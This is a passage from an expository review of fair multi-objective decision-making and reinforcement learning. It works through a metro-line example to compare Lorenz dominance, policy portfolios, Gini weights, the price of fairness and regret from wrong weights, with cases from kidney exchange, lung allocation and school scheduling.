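The exact scores deserve little weight because they differ between the two sets of results. In the 2024 experiments, the Lorenz network's hypervolume with ten groups was 0.71 rather than 0.46, and the Pareto network was still ahead with five groups. In both sets, the Pareto network's performance collapses with many groups.

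The Amsterdam results provide less support. The Pareto network had the higher hypervolume with two and three groups, and the Lorenz network had the higher hypervolume with four (0.41 against 0.17). With five or more groups, every method scored 0.00, probably because each short line left at least one group with no service, which reduces the volume to zero. The Lorenz network had higher Sen welfare than the Pareto network for every number of groups. Phone data were not available for Amsterdam, so the researchers estimated how many people travel between each pair of cells, using a formula in which trips decline with the square of the distance. The scores therefore describe service to estimated journeys, and real travel patterns might favour different lines.

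The researchers criticise equal weighting and maxmin for giving the planner only one policy, but they did not run either as a comparison. A maxmin system would have shown how close the Lorenz network's best line for the worst-off group came to the best possible one, and an equal-weight system would have done the same for total benefit. In theory, the Lorenz front contains both of the best possible lines, but the experiments do not test whether the trained network found either.

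## Small portfolios of policies, chosen from after training

Lorenz dominance leaves the metro planner with four lines, because it allows for every welfare function that meets the three requirements. Kim and colleagues get a shorter list by considering only the power means with p up to 1 and accepting a policy that is nearly the best. The planner therefore chooses the family of formulas before training but leaves p open.

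The result is an α-approximate portfolio, where α is a number between 0 and 1. For every p up to 1, the portfolio must contain a policy that scores at least α times as much as the best available policy. If α is 0.9, a council member can choose any p up to 1 and find a policy in the portfolio that achieves at least 90% of the highest possible score for that p.

For the metro, the better of lines 2 and 3 scores at least about 95% as much as the best line at every p. One of the two is itself the best line for p between about −17.5 and 0.83. At p = 1, line 2 scores 26.7 against 28 for line 1, or 95.2%. As p approaches −∞, the score becomes the lowest return, which is 18 for line 3 against 19 for line 4, or 94.7%. The best single line is line 3, which falls to 74% at p = 1.

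The guarantee applies to scores and does not extend to what each group receives. A council that used the sum of returns as its criterion would lose less than 5% of that sum by accepting line 2 instead of line 1, but residents of A would lose a third of their service.

### How the algorithm finds the policies

The algorithm of Kim and colleagues works upward from a very low p:

1. Start at p₀ = −ln N / ln(1/α), where N is the number of groups.
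2. Find the best policy for the current p and add it to the portfolio.
3. Search for the largest p at which this policy still achieves a share α of the best score.
4. Move to that p and go back to step 2, stopping when p reaches 1.

At p₀, the power mean of any return vector is at most 1/α times its lowest entry. The best policy at p₀ therefore achieves at least α times the optimal value for maxmin (p = −∞) and for every p below p₀.

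The search in step 3 works because a policy's power mean never falls as p rises. Suppose a policy's score at p = −2 is 90% of the best score at p = 0. At p = −1, the policy's score is at least as high as it was at −2, and the best score is no higher than it is at 0, so the policy must still reach 90% of the best score. The same reasoning holds for every p between −2 and 0, so one comparison can cover a whole interval. The algorithm narrows the remaining interval by repeatedly halving it. The test is conservative, so the search may stop a little short of the true limit.

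With three groups and α = 0.9, the metro search starts at about −10.4, where line 3 is best. It moves to about −0.43 and then to 0.29, and line 2 is best at both. The search then reaches 1, so the portfolio contains lines 2 and 3.

Kim and colleagues also prove a limit on the portfolio's size. Each move, except perhaps the last, raises the best achievable score by a factor of at least 1/√α. If κ is the ratio of the highest possible reward to the lowest, the score cannot rise by more than a factor of κ in total. The number of policies is therefore at most about

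2 ln κ / ln(1/α) + 1

For κ = 10, this allows about 45 policies at α = 0.9 and about 8 at α = 0.5. The number of groups does not appear in the formula, but κ is finite only if every reward is above zero.

Limiting the planner to one open parameter keeps the portfolio small. *Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location* (Gupta, Moondra and Singh, 2025) studies the same idea for costs, such as the distance each group has to travel. If the planner wants a near-best option for every possible set of group weights, the portfolio may have to grow exponentially with the number of groups. If one parameter moves the rule from the total cost to the highest cost, the portfolio grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. A planner who might want to favour a particular group may therefore need a much larger portfolio than one who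 treats all groups alike and is unsure only how much priority to give the worst-off.

Gupta and colleagues applied the method to pharmacies in Mississippi. They looked for sites to add 10 pharmacies to the 206 existing branches of three large chains, and divided residents into 16 groups by congressional district, poverty and whether they lived in a town. Every plan in the portfolio reduced the number of "medical deserts" (poor areas far from a pharmacy) from 348 to between 297 and 305, but the plans helped different people. The plan that minimised total distance cut the average journey of poor rural residents by 12% in the second district and 14% in the fourth. The plan that minimised the longest group distance cut it by 19% in the second and by less than 1% in the fourth.

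### Taxis, disaster aid and calls to mothers

Kim and colleagues tested their algorithm in three simulations:

- A taxi serves four routes on a 6 × 6 grid, in a version of the task that Fan and colleagues used.
- An agency divides aid among 12 clusters of neighbourhoods after a natural disaster. Need that it leaves unmet has a 30% chance of growing.
- The Indian charity ARMMAN sends weekly voice messages about health to mothers, and health workers phone a limited number of them to keep them listening. The simulation used data on 2,100 beneficiaries and covered 12 weeks.

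At each of many values of p, they divided the best score in the portfolio by the best score among all candidate policies, and they judged the portfolio by the lowest of these ratios. For comparison, they built portfolios of the same size from random values of p and from random policies. The table gives some of the results.

| Setting | Policies | Algorithm | Random values of p | Random policies |
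|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid | 1 | **0.706** | 0.647 | 0.534 |
| Disaster aid | 2 | **0.904** | 0.890 | 0.568 |
| Disaster aid | 4 | **0.998** | 0.888 | 0.609 |
| Health calls | 1 | **0.924** | 0.716 | 0.479 |
| Health calls | 2 | **0.982** | 0.941 | 0.545 |
| Health calls | 7 | **1.000** | 0.953 | 0.667 |
| Taxi | 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Taxi | 2 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Taxi | 3 | **0.97** | 0.65 | 0.54 |
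| Taxi | 8 | **0.87** | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Taxi | 10 | **0.99** | 0.65 | 0.60 |

In the health simulation, one policy reached 0.924, two reached 0.982, and a third and fourth added nothing. Choosing two values of p at random gave 0.941, so most of the benefit came from optimising for some p, and the careful search added a little more. The search mattered far more for the taxi, where random values of p never got above 0.67.

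The taxi results do not rise steadily with portfolio size, because the algorithm builds each portfolio afresh for a different α, so a larger portfolio need not contain a smaller one. The eight-policy portfolio was supposed to reach 0.9 but reached only 0.87. Kim and colleagues attribute the shortfall to randomness in training. The formal guarantee assumes that the system always finds the best policy for a given p, which this randomness can prevent.

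The health candidates were 200 policies that the researchers had trained beforehand, each on a different reward function. The disaster candidates were 10,000 policies built from simple priorities, such as serving the poorest clusters first. A score of 0.982 means 98.2% of what the best of the 200 health policies achieved. A policy trained directly for a particular p might do better than all 200.

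Searching among trained candidates also takes little computation, since the computer only has to compare their scores. The seven-policy health portfolio needed 69 such searches and the ten-policy taxi portfolio needed 144, which could take too much computation if each search meant training a new policy. Kim and colleagues offer a shortcut that needs only one search per policy but has no guarantee. It tries a very low p, then p = 1, then the middle of whichever interval looks weakest. It reached 0.990 with seven health policies and 0.92 with ten taxi policies.

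### Leaving the Gini weights open

Siddique and colleagues make a different parameter adjustable, the weights in the generalized Gini formula. They train one neural network that takes the current state and a list of weights as inputs. The network estimates each action's future return on each objective, and the system takes the action with the highest Gini score under those weights. During training, the system draws weights at random and reuses recorded experience with many different weights. Afterwards, a user can enter new weights and get a policy without further training.

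They tested three versions on the sea otters and abalone, on a grid with gold, gems and stones to collect, and on an online shop that advertises seven products. All three build on Envelope, an earlier method that learns policies for many weighted sums. The table shows the average number of undominated policies each method found and the hypervolume of its policies, which is in different units for each test.

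| Method | Species: volume | Species: policies | Resources: volume | Resources: policies | Shop: volume | Shop: policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 2.35 | 5.6 | 17.5 | 19.8 | 10.55 | 51.5 |
| Gini | 2.22 | 6.6 | 16.9 | 31.3 | 10.45 | 48.0 |
| Gini with memory | 2.34 | 11.7 | 20.4 | 33.5 | 10.51 | **52.2** |
| Gini with memory and random choices | **2.91** | **15.4** | **24.4** | **36.1** | **10.62** | 51.1 |

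The basic Gini version covered slightly less of the return space than Envelope in every test. Adding memory and random choices raised coverage above Envelope's in the first two tests. In the shop test, the differences were much smaller than the variation between runs. The Gini versions had the highest Gini scores in every test, as expected, since they were trained to maximise them.

Siddique and colleagues then tried weights that the network had not seen in training, using (0.1, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1) in the species test. Envelope let one species crowd out the other, while the Gini versions kept the two closer together. The test is narrower than it looks because Gini weights go by rank, so the first and third settings should describe the same rule. Gini weights let the user set how much priority the worse-off species gets, but not which species to favour.

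The sets are also large. A council could compare two or three metro lines in an evening, but could hardly compare 36 or 51. It could instead enter a few combinations of weights and look at the results, but it would have to decide which weights to try.

### Are fair policies always best under some weighted sum?

Siddique and colleagues defend their approach by claiming that the convex coverage set always contains the return vector of a policy with the highest possible Gini score, so that a system that learns the set will not miss the fairest policy. The set contains every return vector that has the highest weighted sum for at least one list of non-negative weights.

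All five metro lines belong to the convex coverage set. Line 2 is best with weights of 0.28, 0.30 and 0.42 for A, B and C, line 3 is best with 0.2, 0 and 0.8, and line 5 is best when all the weight is on B. Being in the set therefore doesn't show that a line is fair, since every Gini rule ranks line 5 below line 2.

The claim itself fails if the system cannot choose at random. In the earlier coin-toss problem, with returns of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), Gini weights of 0.8 and 0.2 make (1, 1) the fairest single action, with a score of 1 against 0.6 for each of the others. But as with the mixture in the mining example, no weights give (1, 1) the highest weighted sum, so it is outside the convex coverage set.

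The published proof does not account for this. It fixes the order of the weights, finds a policy that is best for that order, and then extends the result to every order. In this example, the best action is (3, 0) when the first group has the larger weight and (0, 3) when the second does, and neither is fair.

The claim holds if policies can choose at random. The coin toss between the first two actions has a Gini score of 1.5, and with equal weights no policy has a higher weighted sum, so it belongs to the set. More generally, once a system can mix policies in any proportion, every undominated vector of average returns is best under some weights. But the coin toss only ties with the two actions it combines, so a system that stored one best policy for each list of weights might never store it. The strongest version of the Gini method makes random choices, so the flaw affects Siddique and colleagues'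 theory more than their best method.

### The objection from discretion

A portfolio lets officials see who gains before they decide what is fair. A council that depends on votes from A could choose line 1 and say that it values the greatest total benefit. If it depended on votes from C, it could choose line 4 and say that it puts the worst-off first. Four of the five lines are best for some p, so the council could cite a principle to justify almost any choice. If it had committed to p = 0 before seeing the lines, it would have had to build line 2.

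Fixing p early only partly solves the problem, because officials who can guess which line each value favours may choose p with that in mind. A short portfolio also limits the harm this can do, since a council offered only lines 2 and 3 cannot build line 1.

Another safeguard would be to hide the names of the groups. Officials would compare returns of 12, 28 and 40 with returns of 18, 20 and 24, without knowing which group gets which return. This would make them judge impartially, provided they could not work out which group was which. But residents would surely want to know what their own neighbourhood gets, and they could not discuss the decision properly without knowing this.

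A longer list may also lead to worse choices. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) gives a numerical example in which a planner decides which of three options people may choose from. Welfare is highest with only one option when people choose badly, and with all three when they choose well. The example concerns people choosing for themselves, but officials can also misread a table of outcomes, and their mistakes then harm other people.

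Defenders can reply that a portfolio makes the trade-off visible. A council that prefers line 2 to line 3 has to accept that C will go without 6 points of service so that A and B can have more. Residents can argue with that, whereas few could argue with a choice of p = −0.5. But this works only if the council publishes the alternatives. If officials see the portfolio in private and announce only the winner, they can choose as they like without the public knowing what the other options were.

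Asking people about abstract priorities can also confuse them. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, interviewed a parent who found a school district survey about equity, excellence and access "completely opaque", even though he parsed complicated texts for a living as a lawyer. That is one person's experience, but it suggests that asking about principles is not necessarily simpler than showing people a few concrete plans.

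### How decision-makers have used sets of options

The best-documented case is the American system for allocating donated lungs, which ranks patients by a weighted score of six factors, including medical urgency, expected survival after transplant and distance from the donor's hospital. *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, 2023) describes how a national committee chose the weights. Committees had usually picked weights, simulated the results and revised the weights if they disliked what they saw. The researchers instead built a dashboard in which users entered the outcomes they wanted, such as fewer deaths or a minimum transplant rate for children, and an algorithm found the weights that came closest.

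The researchers also plotted deaths on the waiting list against the distance that lungs travelled, using only policies that did not widen differences in transplant rates between groups. Some of these policies matched the existing median distance with over 100 fewer deaths a year. The curve bent where distance had a weight of about 10%, and the committee chose 10%. Lower weights sent lungs farther but saved few extra lives, while higher weights caused deaths to rise quickly.

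For blood type, the researchers compared 10,000 policies with random weights. A larger weight on blood type helped patients with type O blood, who are harder to match, but widened the gaps between blood groups. The committee chose a weight of 5%, and the new policy took effect nationwide in March 2023.

Papalexopoulos and colleagues argue that people find it easier to debate outcomes than weights, and the committee's choices fit that view. But the account comes from the team that built the tools, and no second committee worked without the tools for comparison. The committee also chose weights that the team's analysis had highlighted, so whoever draws the curves may considerably influence the decision.

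Efforts to set school timetables have failed as well as succeeded. *From School Buses to Start Times* presents a method, developed in Boston, for districts to explore trade-offs between competing priorities. Boston's School Committee unanimously approved new start times in December 2017. Two weeks later, after protests from parents, community groups and city councillors, the district shelved the plan, according to UVA Darden, the business school where one of the method's developers now works.

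Some of the same researchers then helped San Francisco change the hours of all 133 of its public schools. They used a simpler estimate of bus costs, which let the computer produce a schedule in tens of seconds instead of Boston's 30 minutes. They narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand good schedules and gave officials a spreadsheet that showed the best matches for whichever constraints the officials ticked. *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, the researchers' own study, reports savings of more than $5 million a year. A majority of the elementary school parents and staff who answered a later survey approved of the changes.

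Different tools cannot fully explain the contrast with Boston. San Francisco had to comply with a new state law on start times, and its schools were teaching online when officials made the decision, so families had no current routine for the change to disrupt. In both the lung and the school case, decision-makers searched a large space of options by stating requirements, so neither case shows whether they would choose well from a fixed list of two or three policies.

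San Francisco's officials explored the schedules, but families were surveyed only after the change. A student project from Georgia Tech (2023) broke down about 5,800 of the answers by ethnic group. The average satisfaction score was 3.26 and ranged from 3.68 among Pacific Islander families to 2.98 among African American families and 2.90 among American Indian or Alaskan Native families. *Optimization Meets Participation* proposes a way to involve people earlier when a district redraws its school zones. Those affected would use interactive tools to choose the constraints, including which ones to relax when no plan can satisfy them all.

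## How much total benefit equality costs

Whether a planner fixes a fair rule in advance or chooses from a portfolio, the more equal policy usually has a lower total. The price of fairness measures the loss. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, define it as

price of fairness = (greatest possible total − total under the fair rule) / greatest possible total

For the metro, maxmin chooses line 4, which has a total benefit of 57, 32% less than line 1's total of 84. The Nash criterion chooses line 2, which has a total of 80, 5% less than line 1's.

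Researchers who study how to divide indivisible items often use the same name for a different number. *Settling PROPm and PROPavg in Graphical Resource Allocation* (2026), for example, defines the price as the greatest total divided by the highest total of any fair allocation, in the worst case over all problems of a given kind. A price of 1 means that requiring fairness does not reduce the total. For the metro alone, the ratio for maxmin would be 84/57, or about 1.47.

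### The worst case when groups have equal best outcomes

Bertsimas and colleagues proved limits on the price of two rules that depend only on the number of groups, n:

- maxmin: at most 1 − 4n/(n + 1)²
- proportional fairness: at most 1 − (2√n − 1)/n

Proportional fairness here means choosing the policy with the highest Nash welfare. Under the paper's assumptions, if we switch from that policy to any other, the groups' percentage gains cannot add up to more than their percentage losses.

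The limits rest on two main assumptions. The first is that the set of possible return vectors is convex, which means that the planner can achieve any mixture of two possible vectors, for example by choosing between two policies at random and counting average returns. The second is that every group has the same best possible return.

| Groups | Proportional fairness, 2011 limit | Proportional fairness, exact limit | Maxmin |
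|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 17.9% | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 30.6% | 30.0% | 44.4% |
| 10 | 46.8% | 46.7% | 66.9% |

The maxmin limit is exact, because for every n some problem reaches it. The 2011 limit for proportional fairness is exact only when n is a square number such as 4 or 9. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* later gave the exact figures in the third column.

These losses arise even in a small communication network with two links in a row, each able to carry one unit of data. One user needs only the first link, another needs only the second, and a third needs both. The greatest possible total is 2 units, which leaves the third user with nothing. Maxmin gives each user half a unit, for a total of 1.5 and a loss of 25%. Proportional fairness gives the first two users 2/3 each and the third 1/3, for a total of 5/3 and a loss of 16.7%. Both losses are the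 largest possible with three users.

Maxmin gives up more total benefit than proportional fairness because it keeps helping the third user until all three are equal, although each unit for that user takes one from each of the other two. Proportional fairness stops when the third user has 1/3, where a small percentage gain for that user equals the combined percentage losses of the other two. The difference grows with the number of groups. With 100 groups, maxmin may keep as little as 4% of the greatest possible total, while proportional fairness keeps at least 19%.

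The proof for maxmin is fairly short in outline:

1. Rescale the returns so that each group's best is 1, and let φ be the highest return that all groups can have at once. The total under maxmin is then at least nφ.
2. Because the set is convex, there are group weights, none negative and adding up to 1, for which no policy has a weighted sum above φ. These are the weights that the dual problem finds.
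3. No single weight can exceed φ, because a policy that gives a group its best return of 1 has a weighted sum at least as large as that group's weight.
4. The greatest plain total comes, at most, from fully serving the groups with the lowest weights until the weighted sum reaches φ. The weights of the unserved groups then add up to 1 − φ. Since none exceeds φ, there are at least (1 − φ)/φ such groups, counting a partly served group as a fraction.
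5. The greatest total is therefore at most n − (1 − φ)/φ. Dividing nφ by this gives the share that maxmin keeps, which is lowest when φ = 2/(n + 1) and then equals 4n/(n + 1)².

The proof for proportional fairness uses weights based on the percentage test instead. In the worst case with nine groups, the policy with the greatest total benefit fully serves three groups and gives the other six nothing. Proportional fairness gives the three groups 1/3 each and the six 1/9 each, so the total falls from 3 to about 1.67, a loss of 44%.

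Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, extended the analysis to the whole α-fair family. In the worst case, the share of the total that the planner keeps shrinks in proportion to n^(−α/(α+1)) as the number of groups, n, grows. They also measured the opposite loss, how far the lowest return falls below the maxmin level. In the worst case, the worst-off group keeps a share of that level that shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/α).

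If the number of groups grows a hundredfold, then at α = 1 (Nash welfare) the guaranteed share of the total shrinks by a factor of 10 and the worst-off group's guaranteed share by a factor of 100. At α = 3, the factors are about 32 and 5. In large problems, a higher α therefore protects the worst-off group much better. It also reduces the guaranteed total, by a factor that is smaller than the gain in protection but still serious.

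### Why the metro exceeds the limit

The metro's 32% loss is higher than the 25% limit for three groups because the example violates the limit's two assumptions. The city chooses among five separate lines, so the set of options is not convex, and the groups' best returns are unequal, at 60, 50 and 19. Allowing lotteries over the lines would make the set convex but would not change maxmin's choice, so the unequal best returns explain the excess.

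When the groups' best returns differ, Bertsimas and colleagues apply maxmin to each group's share of its own best. Line 2 gives A 67% of its best, B 56% and C 63%, while every other line leaves at least one group with 40% or less. This version of maxmin therefore selects line 2, which reduces the total benefit by only 5%.

But the rule also changes what counts as worst off. A's 40% service and C's 12% now look almost equal, because C could never have got more than 19%. That may be reasonable if C's residents have little use for a metro, but if C gets little from any line because it is far from the centre, the rule builds that disadvantage into its standard of fairness.

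When the best returns are unequal, the 2011 paper's limits on the loss of total benefit are often too high. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* replaces them with exact limits. For example, if the best returns are 60, 50 and 19 and the planner can use lotteries, the limit falls from 46% to 41% for the share-based version of maxmin, and from 55% to 32% for proportional fairness.

The exact limits are highest when one group's best return is vastly larger than every other group's. For n groups, they then approach 1 − 1/n under both rules, which is 50% for two groups and 67% for three. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) finds the same 50% limit when an agency uses predictions to give a scarce resource to members of two equal-sized groups. In that setting, proportional fairness reaches at least half as many people in need as the most efficient rule would, apart from a small allowance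 for prediction errors. The paper finds no such limit for other measures of benefit.

Maxmin applied to the returns themselves can reduce total benefit even more. Suppose one policy gives two groups (100, 0), another gives them (0, 1), and the planner can mix the two at random. Maxmin on shares gives (50, 0.5) and loses about half of the greatest possible total, while maxmin on returns gives each group 0.99 and loses 98%.

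A lack of convexity alone can also remove the limit. In an example from Bertsimas and colleagues, a planner can give all the resources to one of two people, who then gets a benefit of 1, or split them, which gives each person only a tiny benefit. If that benefit is 0.01, maxmin requires the split, which loses 98% of the possible total. Tossing a coin for all the resources would give each person 0.5 on average, with no loss in the expected total.

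### Losses in kidney exchange

Worst cases do not show how much fairness usually reduces total benefit. Some of the most detailed estimates come from kidney exchange, which helps patients who have a willing donor but cannot accept that donor's kidney. Two or three patient-donor pairs can swap donors, and a donor without a paired patient can start a longer chain. An algorithm looks for the plan with the most transplants.

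*Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (2025), a survey, warns that maximising the number of transplants can repeatedly pass over patients who are hard to match. Many of these patients are highly sensitised, meaning their immune systems would reject most donors' kidneys. John Dickerson, Ariel Procaccia and Tuomas Sandholm introduced the price of fairness to kidney exchange in 2014. In their model of large pools, giving priority to highly sensitised patients reduced the number of transplants by at most 2/33, or about 6%.

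In *Fairness-Aware Kidney Exchange and Kidney Paired Donation*, Zhang, Dai and Li (2025) tested a rule that white and non-white patients who are equally hard to match should have nearly the same average chance of selection. They ran 100 simulations, each with a pool of 80 white and 20 non-white patients, and allowed swaps of two or three pairs. A strict version of the rule reduced total benefit by 6.3%, and a weak version reduced it by 0.7%.

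The weak version gives up little total benefit, partly because it permits large gaps between small groups. Each pool had eight highly sensitised white patients and two highly sensitised non-white patients. Between these two groups, the weak version allowed a gap of 25 percentage points in average selection rates, while the strict version allowed about 6.

For very large pools, Zhang and colleagues calculated a loss of less than 1%, using realistic blood-type frequencies for two pairs of ethnic groups. In a large pool, each patient-donor pair has many possible partners, so the algorithm can rearrange a plan with little loss. Their simplified model gives every possible match the same probability, which overstates how easily highly sensitised patients can be matched. The 6.3% loss in a pool of 100 is therefore a better guide for a small programme.

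Lotteries can further reduce the total benefit lost to equality. In *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange*, Chang, Khare and Shmoys (2026) note that several plans may achieve the maximum number of transplants, but ordinary software returns just one. They choose among these plans at random, with probabilities that follow leximin. They tested this on 25 pools from a real exchange programme's data, each with 200 pairs and 10 unpaired donors. Pairs that the ordinary software almost never selected got a one-in-five chance, and the number of transplants did not fall. Shuffling the order of the software's inputs worked nearly as well.

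Equality can't always be improved without reducing the total, because some pairs do not appear in any of the plans with the most transplants. In one of the paper's examples, pair 1 can swap only with pair 2, but pair 2 could instead join pairs 3 and 4 in a three-way swap. The three-way swap gives the greatest total, three transplants, but leaves out pair 1.

| Rule | Chance of the two-way swap | Chance of the three-way swap | Average transplants | Loss |
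|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0% |
| Nash welfare | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2.67 | 11% |
| Leximin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.5 | 17% |

The loss matters less in a larger pool. Chang and colleagues prove that any pair that belongs to some two-way or three-way swap can be included in a plan with at most three fewer transplants than the maximum. When they allowed only these swaps in the 200-pair pools, the largest plans helped about 47 patients, so three fewer transplants would be a loss of about 6%. In roughly half of the pools, accepting one fewer transplant was enough to give every pair that belonged to a swap some chance of a transplant.

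Counting transplants can also miss the extra resources that fairer plans need. The survey reports evidence that plans that are fairer to highly sensitised patients tend to use longer chains and cycles. Hospitals usually have to perform all the operations in a cycle at once, so a longer cycle needs more surgical teams and operating rooms.

### Air traffic, ride-sharing and power cuts

Reducing total flight delay can make the delay less equal. *Game-theoretic Regulated Decentralized Coordination for Airspace Sector Overload Mitigation* (2025) presents a method for delaying departures so that no region of airspace, or sector, becomes too crowded. Its initial schedules caused about 19,000 minutes of departure delay a day. When the researchers reduced the delay as far as they could without making any sector more crowded, the Gini coefficient of delay across sectors rose from about 0.58 to about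 0.75, so the remaining delay was spread much less evenly. This result compares sectors and does not show whether particular airlines or passengers were treated worse.

Ride-sharing systems can make drivers' results more equal with little loss of total benefit. *RideSkill* (2026) tested a setting that evens out results among vehicles, in simulations of 800 to 1,200 vehicles during the early evening. When idle vehicles stayed where they were, strengthening the setting narrowed the differences without significantly reducing overall performance. The setting had less effect when the system moved idle vehicles to busy areas, because the moves already helped the lowest-earning vehicles. Passengers may fare differently from drivers, so *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) measures fairness for each group separately in a simulation of 1,000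 vehicles in Manhattan. It compares the number of trips per driver and the share of requests served on each route between neighbourhoods.

Electricity operators face a similar choice when they have to cut off some customers to protect the grid. *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* (2024) finds that spreading the cuts much more evenly, with a fairness setting of 0.9, increased the total power cut by at most about 4%. If an operator had to cut 100 units out of 1,000, a 4% increase would mean cutting 4 more units, which is less than 0.5% of the 900 that customers would otherwise have received. The percentage loss therefore depends on whether researchers measure it against the power cut or the power supplied.

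The choice of which benefit to total also matters in health outreach. *Decisions and Deployment* (2026) describes a five-year project that used AI to decide which beneficiaries of a maternal and child health programme to contact. Field studies found that this targeting improved engagement with the programme and health behaviour. These results do not measure how much benefit would be lost by spreading contacts more evenly. To measure that loss, a planner would first have to choose between engagement and health, because a fairer rule might reduce one much more than the other.

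### What makes equality cheap or expensive

Equality reduces total benefit only slightly when many policies have nearly the greatest total, as in a large kidney exchange, because the planner can choose a fairer one among them. In the three-choice decision process from Perny and colleagues, every policy has a total of 7, so equality doesn't reduce the total at all. The loss from maxmin may also be small when groups are similar, for example when everyone's benefits come from the same random distribution, because no one is then systematically harder to help. *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (2026) contrasts such problems with the worst-case limits on this loss, which approach 100% as the number of people grows.

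Diminishing returns also reduce the loss in total benefit. If well-being is the square root of service, the loss under maxmin falls from 32% to 13% (a total of 13.1 against 15.1), and the loss under Nash welfare falls from 5% to zero. Part of the apparent loss from fairness in the original figures may therefore come from measuring service instead of well-being.

Equality is expensive when one group is much harder to help than the others. In a network of ten links, a user who needs all ten takes capacity from ten other users at once. On the metro, helping C becomes steadily more expensive:

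| Change of line | Gain for C | Fall in the total | Cost per point for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 to line 2 | 8 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Line 2 to line 3 | 6 | 18 | 3 |
| Line 3 to line 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The last point gained by C reduces total benefit ten times as much as each of the first eight. The 32% loss under maxmin does not show this difference, so a council that rejected maxmin because of that figure might overlook that C can get more than half of its possible gain with a loss of only 5%.

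### Whose cost is it?

An egalitarian can reply that a lower total is a loss only to people who already judge outcomes by their sum. The formula for the price of fairness uses the sum, which Bertsimas and colleagues say in their 2012 paper they adopt as their measure of efficiency. A supporter of maxmin could equally calculate a price of efficiency, based on the lowest return. By that measure, line 1 loses 79% of the best possible result, because its lowest return is 4 instead of 19.

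The table shows how far each line falls short of the best line under three yardsticks.

| Metro line | Sum | Nash welfare | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | 0% | 29% | 79% |
| Line 2 | 5% | 0% | 37% |
| Line 3 | 26% | 14% | 5% |
| Line 4 | 32% | 20% | 0% |
| Line 5 | 11% | 18% | 47% |

Even people who agree to measure total benefit as a sum may disagree about which sum to use. If the planner weights the groups by population, as in the earlier example, maxmin reduces total benefit by 22% instead of 32%, and Nash welfare reduces it by 9% instead of 5%.

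I think the egalitarian is right that the price of fairness cannot settle the argument, but the lost benefits still matter. Anyone who gives some weight to every group, as Nash welfare does, has to count what A and B lose when the city builds line 4 instead of line 3. Only a strict supporter of maxmin or leximin can ignore that loss, and they should still explain to A and B why they do.

Even if total benefit is the right measure, the policy with the greatest total may be unacceptable to the people it affects. Bertsimas and colleagues describe many proposals for rescheduling American flights that would greatly reduce the total cost of delays, estimated at $10 billion in the year to September 2008. Most had never been adopted, apparently because some airlines might have ended up worse off than under the existing system. If airlines would block the cheapest schedule but accept a fairer one,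 the fairer schedule reduces delays in practice, even though it counts as a loss in the formula.

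## What is lost when weights are fixed in advance

The price of fairness is calculated for a given fair rule, but someone has to choose that rule's weights, and a small change in them can change the decision. Suppose the metro planner uses generalized Gini welfare, which gives the largest weight to the worst-off group. The table shows each line's score as weight moves from the middle group to the worst-off one.

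| Metro line | Weights 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | Weights 0.65, 0.25, 0.10 | Weights 0.75, 0.15, 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | 14.4 | 13.6 | 12.0 |
| Line 2 | **19.6** | 18.8 | 17.2 |
| Line 3 | 19.2 | **19.1** | 18.9 |
| Line 4 | 19.0 | 19.0 | **19.0** |
| Line 5 | 15.5 | 15.3 | 14.8 |

A shift of 0.05 in the largest weight replaces line 2 with line 3, which lowers the total benefit from 80 to 62 and raises the worst-off group's service from 12 to 18. The change happens when the largest weight reaches about 0.63, and line 4 is chosen above 0.70. Few planners could explain why 0.64 is a better weight than 0.62, even though the two select different lines. Kim and colleagues make the same point about power means, where a small change in p can lead to a very different policy.

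The jump is abrupt partly because the city has only five lines. If it could also build routes in between, the best route might change more gradually.

### Regret from a wrong weight

Regret measures how much welfare the planner loses by using the wrong weights. If w is the right list of weights and π′ is the policy that the planner chose with a different list, then

regret = (highest score of any policy under w) − (score of π′ under w)

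| Right weights | Weights used | Line built | Best line | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.65, 0.25, 0.10 | Line 3 | Line 2 | 19.6 − 19.2 = 0.4 (2.0%) |
| 0.65, 0.25, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | Line 2 | Line 3 | 19.1 − 18.8 = 0.3 (1.6%) |

Both mistakes are minor by this measure. A regret of 0.4 is as bad as taking 0.4 percentage points of service from every group.

The two regrets add up to the sum, over the groups, of the change in each weight times the difference between the two lines' sorted returns. Here that is 0.05 × (18 − 12) for the worst-off group plus 0.05 × (28 − 20) for the middle one, or 0.7. A small error in the weights can therefore cause a large regret only if the returns differ enormously.

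A small loss in the score can still hide a large effect on one group, as with a portfolio's guarantee. For example, line 2 serves 40% of A's demand, and line 3 serves 24%.

Large errors in the weights are more serious, as the earlier comparison of the sum with maxmin showed.

A planner who is unsure of the weights can choose the line whose worst regret is smallest. If the largest weight could be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.65, line 2 is the better choice, because its worst regret is 0.3 and line 3's is 0.4. If the weight could be as high as 0.70, line 2's worst regret rises to 1.0, and line 3 becomes the safer choice.

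The calculation requires knowing what each line would do, which is impossible if the system has learned only the best line for one list of weights. Michailidis and colleagues learned a set of policies instead to avoid this risk.

### Setting the weights for donated lungs

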